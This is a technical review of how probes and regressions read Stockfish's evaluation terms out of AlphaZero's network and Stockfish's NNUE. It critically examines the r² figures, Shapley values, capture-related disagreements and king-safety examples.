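None of these comparisons holds material fixed, including those with the raw input. The input shows every piece, and a weighted sum of about 600 of its numbers gives the exact material difference, but the sparse probe did not find that sum. It could read each player's own material from the input, probably because both totals fall together as the game goes on, so a few signs of how far the game has gone are enough to estimate them. It could predict the difference between the totals only after the network was trained, and it did so better in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude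 that the later layers encode the difference compactly, while the sparsity penalty stops the probe from using enough of the board when it reads the input.

Plain piece counts would predict a large part of Stockfish's total, but the probe on the input mostly misses that part. The improvement from the input to layer 10 could therefore come partly from the network gathering the material count into a few activations, where a sparse probe can use it. Measuring how much each layer improves on a prediction from the five piece count differences alone would avoid this problem, as long as the probe's penalty did not apply to the counts.

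### When and where the terms become readable

Early in training, the probes can hardly predict Stockfish's total score from any layer. Their r² starts to rise substantially after about 16,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps on, the r² after ten layers is above 0.75, and it stops improving by about 128,000 steps. For many other terms, r² begins to rise at about 32,000 steps. A second training run from different random weights produced very similar results.

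AlphaZero's play changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy head spread its probability almost evenly over the possible first moves, then quickly adopted the standard ones. In matches between saved versions, the 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. Against the 64,000-step version, it lost 79 games, drew 20 and won one. Kramnik thought king safety made the main difference in the second match. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. The timing suggests that the probes are tracking something connected with playing strength, though it doesn't link any particular term to any particular move.

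In the trained network, most scores climb over the early layers and level off at around layer 10. Other terms follow different paths:

| Term | How readable it is in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Rises through the whole network |
| Material difference, textbook values | Rises with depth |
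| Stockfish's material term | Falls in later layers after about 100,000 training steps |
| Stockfish's threats term | Fairly low; peaks early, then falls |
| Stockfish's imbalance term | Peaks early; unreadable in the last layer |
| Own pawns on the same colour as one's only bishop | Low even at its peak |

The mate threat depends on a possible future move, so the network must look at least one move ahead before any search begins. It also does this for the opponent, even though it isn't the opponent's turn. Stockfish's formula needs this less because the engine's search finds the mate.

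The feature in the last row is one of several pawn features that score poorly, and a few features stay near zero in every layer throughout training. Pawns usually outnumber other pieces, so a pawn feature may depend on many squares at once, which the penalty discourages. This feature is also not a simple sum, because which pawns count depends on the colour of the bishop's squares. Stockfish's bishop term penalises bishops whose own pawns stand on their colour, so these probes don't detect at least one ingredient of the formula in AlphaZero's network, though the network may still use it in another form.

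McGrath and colleagues think that the layers after the tenth either choose moves or compute features that are not on their list. If those layers compute other features, half of the network may be working on things that Stockfish's formula has no term for. If they mostly choose moves, we can learn little about evaluation from the second half.

### Why some terms fade

McGrath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the fall in threats, material and imbalance. The network may use a term in a further calculation and then discard it, or it may keep the term in a non-linear form that a weighted sum cannot recover. In either case, the later layers no longer represent the term as Stockfish does, and the heads probably do not use it directly.

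A network can make a term harder to read by using it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Stockfish's threats term is $2A + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are two kinds of threat that vary independently and by equal amounts. If an early layer holds $A$ and $B$ separately, the probe can give them weights of 2 and 1 and score perfectly, apart from the effect of the penalty. If a later layer keeps only $A + 2B$, because $B$ matters more to AlphaZero's results, the probe's r² cannot exceed 0.64, even though the network still takes both kinds of threat into account.

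To explain the low scores for threats in general, McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish, or may spread the information over many activations. Different values alone would not lower the scores, because the probe learns its own weights. They would do so only where the network has already combined the threats into fewer numbers.

There is separate evidence that the network does compute threats. The same researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, without giving it any chess terms, to split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern in the first layer marks squares that a piece can reach along a diagonal, up to three squares away, and later layers extend the range. Another, in the third layer, shows how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which is useful for working out exchanges. Most of the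 patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

An individual activation can respond to the same feature across layers or change what it responds to. McGrath and colleagues measured how each activation's value varied with the pieces on the board over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation for the square e4 responds to opposing pawns in the centre from layer 1 to layer 20. Another responds first to an enemy bishop in the centre, then to an enemy pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

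The network's last layer must still contain information about where the pieces stand, because the policy head has to put probability on legal moves. Since Stockfish's terms depend on little else, a powerful enough probe could probably recompute most of them from layer 20. So "discarded" can only mean that the network drops a term's computed value. This also makes the two explanations hard to tell apart with a non-linear probe. If the probe succeeded, the network might have stored the term in a non-linear form, or the probe might have computed it from the positions of the pieces. Pálsson and Björnsson have compared several kinds of probe on a chess engine, partly because of such doubts.

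Material is the most puzzling case, because the textbook material difference becomes easier to read in deeper layers while Stockfish's material term becomes harder to read. The preprint at one point calls the latter "piece count difference", but labels it as Stockfish's term, which also scores the square each piece stands on. Perhaps the later layers keep a count of the pieces and drop Stockfish's adjustments for squares, or replace them with something better. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it fits the evidence only if those adjustments account for much of the term's variation in these positions. If it is right, the two evaluation functions share a basic piece count but differ in how they adjust it for squares.

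The same fall appears in a different kind of network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports up to 85 per cent accuracy for human concepts in the early layers of a chess transformer, and lower accuracy in the deeper layers. The concepts and scoring differ, so we can't compare the sizes of the two falls, but the pattern is probably not just a quirk of AlphaZero's design.

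### What an r² of 0.75 shows

An r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total is weaker evidence that the two engines agree than it appears, because the probe's weights come from fitting Stockfish's score, not from AlphaZero. In *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, Pálsson (2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well a probe detects a concept and how important the concept is to the network.

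Material also makes up a large part of the total. Nobody has published its share for Stockfish 8 on these positions, but *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* puts it at 0.573 for the classical formula in Stockfish 14.1. Suppose that the same share held here and that the probe read material perfectly. It would then have 0.573 from material alone and would need another 0.177 to reach 0.75. The rest of the total accounts for 0.427, so the probe would have to explain

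$$\frac{0.75 - 0.573}{1 - 0.573} \approx 0.41$$

or about 41 per cent of the variation that material leaves over. On this estimate, the layer contains a fair amount of Stockfish's judgement about mobility, king safety and the other terms, but less than half of it in a form that the probe can read.

The estimate is only an illustration, since it mixes two versions of Stockfish and two sets of positions. Material on its own may also explain more than 0.573, because it overlaps with the other terms. The result is sensitive to this number:

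| Share of the total that material explains | Share of the rest needed to reach 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.573 | 41% |
| 0.65 | 29% |
| 0.70 | 17% |

The calculation also assumes that the probe's errors on material do not cancel its errors on everything else. If the two are uncorrelated, 41 per cent is a minimum, because any error on material would require the probe to be more accurate on the rest. But suppose the probe tends to overrate material in positions where it underrates the rest. If the total has a variance of 1, the errors on material could have a variance of 0.20 and the errors on the rest 0.35, with a covariance of −0.15. The combined error is then 0.20 + 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.25, which still gives an r² of 0.75, although the probe explains only 18 per cent of the variance that material does not.

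Such cancelling is plausible. By layer 10 the network may already have a rough estimate of who is winning, which a probe could use directly without reading material and the other terms separately. The probe would then predict Stockfish's total fairly well because both engines are usually right about who stands better. The few very large errors, which involve queens about to be captured, show that the probe picks up some things Stockfish's static score ignores.

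### Ordering positions in the last layers

In a later Google DeepMind project, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) searched for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players do not. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, concentrates on the end of the network, where Stockfish's terms become harder to read. They looked for layers where positions from AlphaZero's own games produce more varied activations than positions from human games. They measured variety by counting the independent directions in which the activations vary across 17,184 positions of each kind.

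In the last layer before the two heads, human games gave 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's games gave 8,269, even though the raw positions from AlphaZero's games were slightly less varied. The difference is only about 5 per cent, but it matters for the earlier probes, which McGrath's team fitted entirely on human games. Those positions may never activate some of what the network uses in its own games.

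Schut's team represented a concept as a vector $v$ with one weight for each activation in a layer, much like a probe. But the vector doesn't have to predict an amount. It only has to satisfy a list of inequalities, and the method chooses the vector with the smallest total weight that does so. For a labelled concept, an inequality might require

$$v \cdot z \geq 0$$

for each position in which the concept is present. Other inequalities compare two cases, and require a higher value of $v \cdot z$ where the concept is present than where it is absent. Schut and colleagues used labelled concepts for single positions, including Stockfish's terms, only to check that the method worked before they searched for new ideas.

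Constraint satisfaction is the share of such inequalities that hold when the researchers test the vector. A score of 1.0 is a weaker result than an r² of 1, because an inequality tests only which side of a line a position falls on, or which of two positions ranks higher. A vector could score 1.0 by ranking every position with extra material above every position without it, even if it didn't distinguish a one-pawn lead from a nine-pawn lead. The baseline also differs from that of r². If every inequality compares two positions, a random vector will satisfy about half of them, so a score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

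In AlphaZero's late layers, the preprint reports a score of 1.0 for the presence of a piece and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Stockfish's total material. The perfect score makes sense because the network needs the pieces' positions to the end to choose a legal move. The lower scores are consistent with the earlier probes, in which Stockfish's material term faded. They show that no single short list of weights reliably puts positions in Stockfish's order. They don't show that the network has lost the information about material, because a layer that still shows which pieces are on the board contains most of what is needed to count them. The preference for small weights may add to the difficulty, as it did for the sparse probes, because the presence of a piece may depend on a few activations while total material depends on the whole board.

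## AlphaZero: predicting the network's verdict from Stockfish's terms

A probe can read king safety from a layer even if the network's evaluation doesn't depend on it. To connect the terms with the evaluation, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value head's output directly from Stockfish's terms. They repeated this for versions of the network saved during training, which shows when each term starts to matter to the evaluation.

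### The regression

They used six of Stockfish 8's twelve terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each term by its standard deviation, which puts all six on the same scale, and fitted

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_6 c_6 + b)$$

Here the $c$'s are the scaled terms and $\hat{v}$ is the predicted output, between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. The weights minimise the average absolute difference between $\hat{v}$ and the real output over 100,000 positions. The value head's last step is also a tanh, so the fit tests whether a weighted sum of the terms matches the number the network computes just before that step.

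Suppose king safety has a weight of 0.1. If king safety improves by one standard deviation and the other five terms stay the same, the sum inside the tanh rises by 0.1. In a balanced position, this raises the predicted value by about 0.1, which is about five percentage points of expected score. If the predicted value is already 0.9, it rises by only about 0.02.

### The order in which the terms gain weight

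The preprint and the journal version agree that material becomes important early in training and king safety, threats and mobility later, but they differ on space.

| Term | Preprint (2021) | Journal version (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | First, at about 16,000 steps | Differs from zero by 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | From about 32,000 steps | Differ from zero only after 8,000 steps, and grow substantially from 32,000 |
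| Space | Late and small | Differs from zero by 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Slightly negative, negligible | Very small weight at 32,000 steps, then back to about zero |

Part of the difference comes from how the dates are defined. The journal version covers three training runs and gives the step at which a weight becomes statistically distinguishable from zero, which can happen while the weight is still tiny. The early result for space is hard to interpret because the network has learned very little after 2,000 steps, and something as crude as a preference for advanced pawns could give space some weight.

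The order fits Kramnik's review of the games. He thought the earliest versions he compared differed in how they handled material, and the next ones in how they handled king safety. He again saw king safety as the main improvement between 64,000 and 128,000 steps. The later version could predict which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted its opponent's sacrifices, defended well and won.

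Threats gain weight in the regression even though they are harder to read with probes in the later layers, which suggests that the network uses information about threats before the last layer and passes on only the result. Imbalance has almost no weight, and probes cannot read it from the last layer. McGrath and colleagues consider this consistent with imbalance playing no direct part in the evaluation. However, the regression tests only Stockfish's formula for scoring combinations of pieces, so AlphaZero's evaluation may still take the bishop pair into account.

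### What a weight means when material is in the formula

If AlphaZero's evaluation depended only on Stockfish's material score, mobility would get a weight near zero. The side with more pieces usually has more mobility, but material would already account for that connection. The weights on mobility, king safety and threats are therefore evidence that the two engines' evaluations have something in common besides material. When the other terms are equal, AlphaZero rates a position higher if Stockfish scores it higher on one of these terms.

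However, a single material term does not fully control for material, because it doesn't allow each piece's value to be adjusted separately, as five piece count differences would. If AlphaZero values a queen more highly than Stockfish 8 does, part of the difference may be attributed to another term that tends to be higher for the side with the queen, such as mobility.

A weight can also include the effect of something outside the formula. The six terms leave out Stockfish's separate scores for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Well-placed pieces usually have many squares to move to, so some of mobility's weight may reflect piece placement instead. Because this is a regression on existing positions, it shows that the network's evaluation varies with a term, but not that the network computes that term.

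The weights also don't show directly whether AlphaZero values the terms as much as Stockfish does, because a term can have a small scaled weight just by varying little in the sample. Stockfish adds its terms up, so if a linear version of this regression predicted Stockfish's total from all twelve terms, each scaled weight would be proportional to the term's standard deviation. If material had a standard deviation of 300 centipawns and king safety one of 60, Stockfish's weights for them would be in the ratio 5 to 1. If AlphaZero's were 2 to 1, it would be counting each centipawn of king safety two and a half times as heavily, relative to material, as Stockfish does.

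### Why the weights do not show the fit

Neither the preprint nor the journal version reports how closely the fitted formula predicts the value head's output. That figure would be the strongest evidence of whether the two evaluation functions are the same, and the weights cannot substitute for it.

To see why, imagine that AlphaZero's evaluation is exactly

$$v = \tanh(0.5\,m + 0.2\,k + u)$$

where $m$ is scaled material, $k$ is scaled king safety, and $u$ is everything the network takes into account that Stockfish has no term for. Assume that the three are independent and that $u$ is as often positive as negative. Material and king safety contribute a variance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 to the sum inside the tanh. If $u$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, the two terms explain 88 per cent of the variance of that sum. If it has a standard deviation of 0.7, they explain only 37 per cent. The regression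 would find weights of 0.5 and 0.2 in both cases, given enough positions.

The weights stay the same because a fit that minimises absolute error predicts the median. The tanh keeps values in the same order, so the median of $v$ is still $\tanh(0.5m + 0.2k)$, however much $u$ varies. Squared error would fit the mean, which is closer to zero because the tanh flattens at its ends, so the weights would be lower when $u$ is large. This may be why squared error gave McGrath's team piece values that were too low. Absolute error avoids that problem, but we then can't tell from the weights how much the formula leaves out.

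The error bars in the journal version show how much the weights vary between training runs, not how well the formula fits the network. A formula that misses most of what the network does could still get nearly identical weights in every run. A useful report would give the error on new positions for the five piece counts alone, then with Stockfish's other terms added.

### The largest disagreements

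McGrath and colleagues looked closely at individual disagreements between Stockfish's total and the probe that predicts it from layer 10, but not at those between Stockfish and the value head. They picked out the positions where the probe's squared error was above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000 in the test set. These include the 12 positions mentioned earlier, in which White could capture Black's queen and which the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did.

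This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if White could take the queen in one position out of ten, the chance that White could do so in all 12 of 12 randomly chosen positions would be one in a trillion. The likely reason is that Stockfish's static score counts only the pieces now on the board, while the network's activations also reflect the coming capture.

The linear prediction itself may also contribute to these errors. With an r² of 0.75, it pulls extreme scores towards the average, so positions that Stockfish scores at −1000 centipawns would come out at around −750 if the average is near zero. The probe would then score such positions better for White than Stockfish does, even if the layer contained nothing about captures. Players often resign when they are permanently a queen down, so in human games many positions with such extreme scores may be in the middle of an exchange.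 Testing the probe on positions where White is a queen down and cannot win it back could separate the two explanations. If the errors are just as large there, the captures explain little. McGrath and colleagues do not report this test, and they present their own explanation as a hypothesis.

### Why Stockfish can leave captures to its search

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that a classical engine's raw evaluation is considered accurate only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks left to resolve. The engine therefore runs a quiescence search at the end of each line, a short extra search that mainly tries captures, and uses the evaluation function only within that search.

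Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White can take Black's queen in return. With textbook piece values, the static evaluation is −9 for White. The quiescence search lets White choose between accepting that score and trying a capture. Taking the queen brings the score back to 0, and if Black then has no good capture, the search returns 0. The −9 never affects Stockfish's choice of move, so its developers had little reason to correct it in the evaluation function.

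The static evaluation partly accounts for possible captures. According to McGrath and colleagues, Stockfish 8's threats term includes hanging pieces, which the opponent can capture for nothing or for less than they are worth. But the bonuses for threats are small compared with the values of the pieces themselves. In Stockfish's 2022 weights, the bonus for a safe pawn attacking a piece is about a fifteenth of a queen's value in the middlegame.

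This also affects the regression above. A queen about to be captured adds a little to Stockfish's threats term but may change AlphaZero's evaluation enormously. Part of the weight on threats could therefore come from the network predicting captures, rather than from the two engines valuing lasting threats similarly.

### Why AlphaZero's network has to anticipate them

AlphaZero has no quiescence search. Each simulation follows a line of moves to a position the search has not yet expanded, and the network evaluates that position as it stands. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network has to look ahead because a simulation may stop halfway through an exchange. If the network scored the position after Black's capture as −0.95 for White, the search would give the whole line a low value, and later simulations would tend to avoid it even though White recaptures on the next move.

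Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaZero averages the evaluations in each branch, so errors tend to cancel out, whereas a classical search can carry its largest error back to the current position. But errors cancel only if some evaluations are too high and others too low. A network that just counted pieces would always underrate the side about to recapture, and averaging would reduce that error without canceling it.

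AlphaZero's training would teach the network about captures even without this pressure from the search. The value head is trained to predict the result of the game, so positions from the middle of exchanges get the same kind of label as any others. If White wins a quarter of the games from such positions, loses a quarter and draws half, the average result is 0. Predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting −0.95 gives 1.40. Training therefore pushes the network towards the value after the recapture.

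In the 2017 match, Stockfish also searched almost 900 times as many positions per second as AlphaZero (70 million compared with 80,000). A fast evaluation function can leave captures to the search, while a slow one has to extract more information from each position.

### A difference of opinion or a division of labour

The two functions are mathematically different, since they give very different scores to these positions. But this is little evidence of a difference in chess judgement, because both engines account for White taking the queen. Stockfish does this in its search, and AlphaZero does it at least partly in its network.

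One way to check this is to let Stockfish play out the captures and then compare the scores again. If its new score is close to the network's, the gap arose only because the network's evaluation accounts for captures that Stockfish leaves to its search. If a large gap remains, the two functions evaluate the position differently, perhaps because only one of them penalizes White for an unsafe king after the exchange.

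It is less clear where to stop the search. A deep enough search would also settle many disagreements about king safety, because the attack would either succeed or fail. With unlimited search, both engines would reach the correct result in every position, and their evaluations would no longer differ. The end of the quiescence search is a sensible place to compare evaluations, since that is where Stockfish's evaluation function is meant to be accurate. The comparison still isn't completely fair, because a quiescence search can't find a bishop sacrifice that works because of a quiet move several moves later, while a network trained on results may have learned to recognise it.

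### Choosing positions to compare

After resolving the captures, a researcher can compare the two evaluation functions in two ways. The first is to run both on the quiet position at the end of the exchange, which tests whether they score the same board similarly. The second is to compare the network's output for the original position with Stockfish's score after the quiescence search, which also tests whether the network's output accounts for the coming captures. A low correlation in the second comparison could mean either that the network evaluates positions differently or that it misses tactics, so it makes sense to report both comparisons.

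A simpler option is to keep only quiet positions, those where the quiescence search changes Stockfish's score by less than, say, 20 centipawns. This is better than excluding every position with a legal capture, which would remove far too many, since most captures are bad moves. Keeping only quiet positions leaves fewer serious threats in the sample, so it provides less evidence about whether the engines agree on them.

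A few unresolved captures can greatly lower the correlation between two evaluation functions, especially in samples with equal material. Such samples exclude the middle of a queen exchange, where one side has an extra queen, but they still include positions where a player has left a queen to be taken. For example, if two functions, one of them the network's, share a part with a standard deviation of 50 centipawns and each has an independent part of the same size, their correlation is 0.50. If a queen is about to fall in one position out of a hundred, equally often for each side, and only the network's score changes, by 900 centipawns, the correlation drops to 0.31, although the functions agree as much as before about the other 99 positions.

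## Stockfish: its neural network against its classical evaluation

The AlphaZero studies compare a network with another program's classical evaluation, and they don't report how closely the two evaluations match. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson made a more direct comparison, because Stockfish 14.1 (2021) contained both a neural network (NNUE) and a classical evaluation that worked with the same search. The classical evaluation's thirteen terms explain either half or three quarters of the variation in NNUE's score, depending on which of the published numbers is right, and material explains most of that.

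### How NNUE turns a position into a score

NNUE's input records which piece stands on which square, separately for each square the king could be on. For example, one input is 1 if an enemy knight stands on f6 while one's own king stands on g8, and 0 otherwise. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021) explains that the program mirrors the board where necessary to keep the king on the e- to h-files, which halves the size of the first layer. That leaves 32 king squares, 11 kinds of piece (the two kings share one) and 64 squares for the piece, or 22,528 inputs. At most 32 of them are 1 at any time. Because every input refers to the king's position, even a simple weighted sum can score an attacker near the king differently from one far away.

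The first layer turns these inputs into 1,024 numbers, once from White's side and once from Black's. It has about 23 million weights, nearly all of the network's total. The resulting 2,048 numbers then go into one of eight small sub-networks, which reduces them to 8, expands those to 32 and combines these into a single number. The number of pieces on the board, $n$, decides which sub-network runs:

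$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{4} \right\rfloor$$

A full board uses sub-network 7, and an ending with four pieces or fewer uses sub-network 0. The invented position near the start of this report has 17 pieces, so it uses sub-network 4, and any capture would switch it to sub-network 3. The classical formula also changes with the phase of the game, but it measures the phase without counting pawns, so an exchange of pawns can switch NNUE to another sub-network without changing the formula's middlegame weight.

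Another path skips the sub-networks. Each input also has eight values, one for each phase, and the network adds up the values for the current phase and passes the sum directly to the output. The classical formula computes its material term in almost the same way, giving each piece a value that depends on its type, its square and the phase. The main difference is that NNUE's values also depend on where the king is. On this path, the two functions share some steps as well as results. But the developers designed in that similarity, so it is little evidence that a network would find it by itself.

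### Dividing r² among the terms

Pálsson and Björnsson used linear regression to predict each function's score from the thirteen terms, with weights chosen to minimize squared error. To measure how much each term contributed, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. A term's Shapley value is the average increase in r² from adding it to the regression, taken over all the orders in which the terms can be added.

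Suppose that material alone predicts a network's score with an r² of 0.50, mobility alone with 0.20, and both together with 0.55:

| Order | Material adds | Mobility adds |
|---|---|---|
| Material first | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Mobility first | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.425 | 0.125 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.55, as they should. Mobility's value is 0.125, although mobility adds only 0.05 once material is known. The Shapley value of each of the other terms usually includes part of what that term shares with material, because Shapley values don't hold material fixed.

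A term can have a positive Shapley value even if the network does not use it. If a network's score exactly equaled the material term, and mobility had a correlation of 0.6 with material, mobility alone would predict the score with an r² of 0.36. Mobility's Shapley value would be 0.18, although its regression weight would be zero.

Thirteen terms have more than six billion possible orders, so Pálsson and Björnsson took a random sample of them. These are their results, with the seven smallest terms combined:

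| Term | NNUE | Classical formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats, space, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 1.000 |

In this sample, material and imbalance together account for 0.452 of the variation in NNUE's evaluation, out of the 0.749 explained, and 0.649 of the variation in the classical formula's. The ten positional terms, from passed pawns down, cover everything chess players would call positional judgement, but they account for only 0.110 of the variation for NNUE and 0.204 even for Stockfish's own formula.

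"Winnable" fits neither group. It adjusts the score according to how likely the leading side is to win, so it depends on the sum of the other terms, including material. Its regression weight is lower for NNUE than for the classical formula, yet its Shapley value is higher. This can happen for the same reason mobility got credit in the example above. The sign of "winnable" often shows which side is ahead according to the classical formula, and that alone would help predict NNUE's score.

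Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that NNUE puts less weight on material than the formula does. Their table is weak evidence for this, because the terms together explain less of NNUE's score than of the formula's. Material makes up 57 per cent of what the terms explain for the formula and 55 per cent for NNUE. The difference is much clearer for king safety, whose share is 8.6 per cent for the formula and 2.5 per cent for NNUE, and for passed pawns, whose share is 4.5 per cent for the formula and 7.3 per cent for NNUE.

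### Half or three quarters

The Shapley values in the NNUE column add up to about three quarters, but the study's text puts the total below half, and the caption to its chart of the regression weights gives r² as 0.497. These numbers can't describe the same regression, because Shapley values of r² always add up to the r² of the full regression. This holds even with sampling, because the gains in every random order add up to the full r², so their averages do too. Confusing r with r² wouldn't explain the gap either, since the square root of 0.497 is 0.705. For the classical formula, the two numbers agree apart from rounding, at 1.000 and 0.999.

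*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), the thesis cited earlier under its Icelandic title, reprints both numbers and puts the explained share at about 50 per cent, but doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the two calculations used different positions, or one left out extreme scores, which can change r² a great deal. Rerunning the public code would probably settle the question. For now 0.497 seems the safer figure, since the study states it directly, while 0.749 comes only from adding up the column.

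The classical evaluation is a weighted sum of the thirteen terms, with every weight equal to 1, so its squared correlation with NNUE's score can't exceed the r² of the best weighted sum. The correlation between the two scores is therefore at most about 0.70 if that r² is 0.497, and at most 0.87 if it is 0.749.

The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for the partial correlation with Stockfish's material term held fixed. It is the square root of the share of the remaining variation that the other terms could explain:

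| Reading of the numbers | Full r² | Material | Highest partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated r², with material as in the table | 0.497 | 0.412 | 0.38 |
| The stated r², with the whole column scaled down to fit it | 0.497 | 0.273 | 0.55 |
| The table as printed | 0.749 | 0.412 | 0.76 |

For the reasons given earlier, the true value is probably lower in each case. Even so, the relationship ranges from weak to fairly strong.

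The study describes the 50 per cent result as a sign of considerable disagreement, while the thesis presents it as evidence that the network contains a substantial amount of knowledge that people can understand. Both are reasonable descriptions of the raw number, but most of that knowledge may be about material.

Part of the unexplained half may also be unrelated to positional judgement. Pálsson and Björnsson drew their positions at random and don't mention removing those with captures pending. Including such positions can greatly lower the agreement. Pálsson also points out that a regression of this kind can find only concepts that give one side an advantage, so it misses features that affect both sides equally.

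Their regression with the five piece count differences, described earlier, comes closer to holding material fixed. Its chart shows positive weights for mobility, passed pawns, threats and king safety. So when the piece counts and the other features are equal, NNUE's score tends to be higher for the side with the higher king safety score from Stockfish. Space has a negative weight, perhaps because mobility already covers what is useful about it.

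### Reading the terms inside the network

Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted linear probes to the network's input and to its first hidden layer. They used ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and so shrinks them without setting them to zero. A probe can therefore still recover a term that the network spreads over many activations. The sparse probes used on AlphaZero recovered such terms poorly.

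Pálsson and Björnsson tested eight terms from the classical evaluation, and all of them could be predicted more accurately from the network's first layer than from its input. The r² for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the r² for space hardly rose. Material had the highest r², and threats and king safety had the lowest. They take the increases as a sign that the network learns to represent the terms.

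The increases may partly have another cause. Taking weighted sums of the inputs can't give a linear probe new information, because any weighted sum of the results is also a weighted sum of the inputs. The improvement has to come from the next step, which sets negative numbers to 0 and caps large ones, or from the probe having fewer values to handle. The input has 45,056 numbers for the two sides together, enough for a probe to fit many chance patterns in 100,000 positions, while the first layer has only 2,048. Probing an untrained first layer of the same size would help show how much of the gain comes from training, but the study reports no such control.

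The smaller number of values should help all the terms, so it is harder to explain the contrast between them this way. "Winnable" depends on combinations, such as which side is ahead and how many pawns are left, so a weighted sum of individual pieces on squares predicts it poorly. The first layer seems to provide at least some of those combinations.

Pálsson and Björnsson examined the network only up to its first hidden layer. After that layer, the network compresses the information much more, and only one of the eight sub-networks runs for any given position. The low score for king safety therefore doesn't rule out that a sub-network computes something similar later.

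They also probed each phase of the game separately:

| Term | How readable it is in different phases |
|---|---|
| Material | High throughout |
| Winnable and passed pawns | Rises as pieces leave the board |
| King safety and threats | Low, but somewhat higher early in the game and again with five to eight pieces left |

These changes don't necessarily mean that the network uses a term more in one phase than in another. Passed pawns are more common in endgames, so the term varies more there, and greater variation alone can raise r². The king safety term may also measure something different in endgames, because Stockfish's version includes an endgame penalty for a king far from its pawns. That penalty has little to do with attacks on the king and should be easy to read from an input built around the king's square.

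### Positions where the two verdicts clash

To find out why the two functions disagreed, Pálsson and Björnsson examined by hand positions in which the functions favoured opposite sides by a clear margin. They found that NNUE was generally better at evaluating threats, including forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote. They show four examples but don't report how many positions they found or how often each kind occurred.

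In one position, White has a rook, a knight and four pawns against two rooks and five pawns, so Black is three points ahead by the textbook values. But White's knight can move to f6, giving check and attacking a rook on d7. After Black moves the king, White takes the rook and is two points ahead. Before the knight moves, NNUE's score favours White, while the classical score favours Black.

In another example, a pawn ending, White has two pawns and Black has one. White's h-pawn and Black's b-pawn are both two moves from promotion, but Black moves next and will promote first, giving check with the new queen. NNUE's score correctly favours Black, while the formula's favours White.

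A short search solves both positions, so these disagreements are largely another case of the division of labour described earlier. NNUE's evaluation accounts for the fork before it happens because its training targets were largely evaluations produced by search.

According to Pálsson and Björnsson, McGrath's team attributed AlphaZero's ability to anticipate captures to its use of one network that learns both to evaluate positions and to predict moves. NNUE has no policy head and never learns to predict moves, yet in these examples its evaluation still takes account of some tactics, so learning to predict moves may help but isn't necessary for this.

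### King attacks that the formula overrates

The other two examples involve king safety. In the first, White is two pawns ahead and has a passed pawn on the sixth rank, but Black's queen stands close to White's king, with a rook far behind it on the same file. The classical formula favours Black, mainly because of its king safety term. In the second, White is attacking and Black is three pawns ahead. NNUE slightly favours the defending side in both positions, and Pálsson and Björnsson consider this correct. They found that the formula often overestimates the danger when a queen or rook can attack the king immediately.

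From this and the low score for king safety in their other tests, they infer that NNUE has learned a different and more effective way to evaluate king safety. They argue that the network must understand king safety in some form, because otherwise it couldn't evaluate attacks correctly.

The two positions are weak evidence for this, because in both the defender also has more material. A function that ignored the kings and counted pawns would favour the same side as NNUE. The mating attacks that NNUE evaluates correctly are better evidence, particularly if the attacker has less material, but the study gives no details of them.

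The choice of positions may also make the formula look worse than it is. Pálsson describes looking for disagreements in which the classical score depended mainly on king safety. Suppose the formula overestimates some attacks and underestimates just as many. A search for positions where it scores the danger much higher than NNUE does will mostly turn up the overestimates. A fair test would also include attacks that NNUE scores much higher than the formula does, and would use a deep search to decide which score was more accurate.

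Several explanations could account for the low scores for king safety. NNUE's static score might depend little on the king because the search handles most long-term attacks. NNUE might use the same features as Stockfish's formula, such as weak squares, pawn shelter and attacking pieces, but weight them differently. Or it might recognise particular patterns of attack that the formula does not include.

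Stockfish squares its danger total, which could explain a small loss in the term's probe score, but hardly one of the lowest scores of any term. A network might represent the total without squaring it, which would make the term harder for a linear probe to read. But if the totals follow an exponential distribution, with small ones common and large ones rare, the unsquared total still predicts its square with an r² of 0.80.

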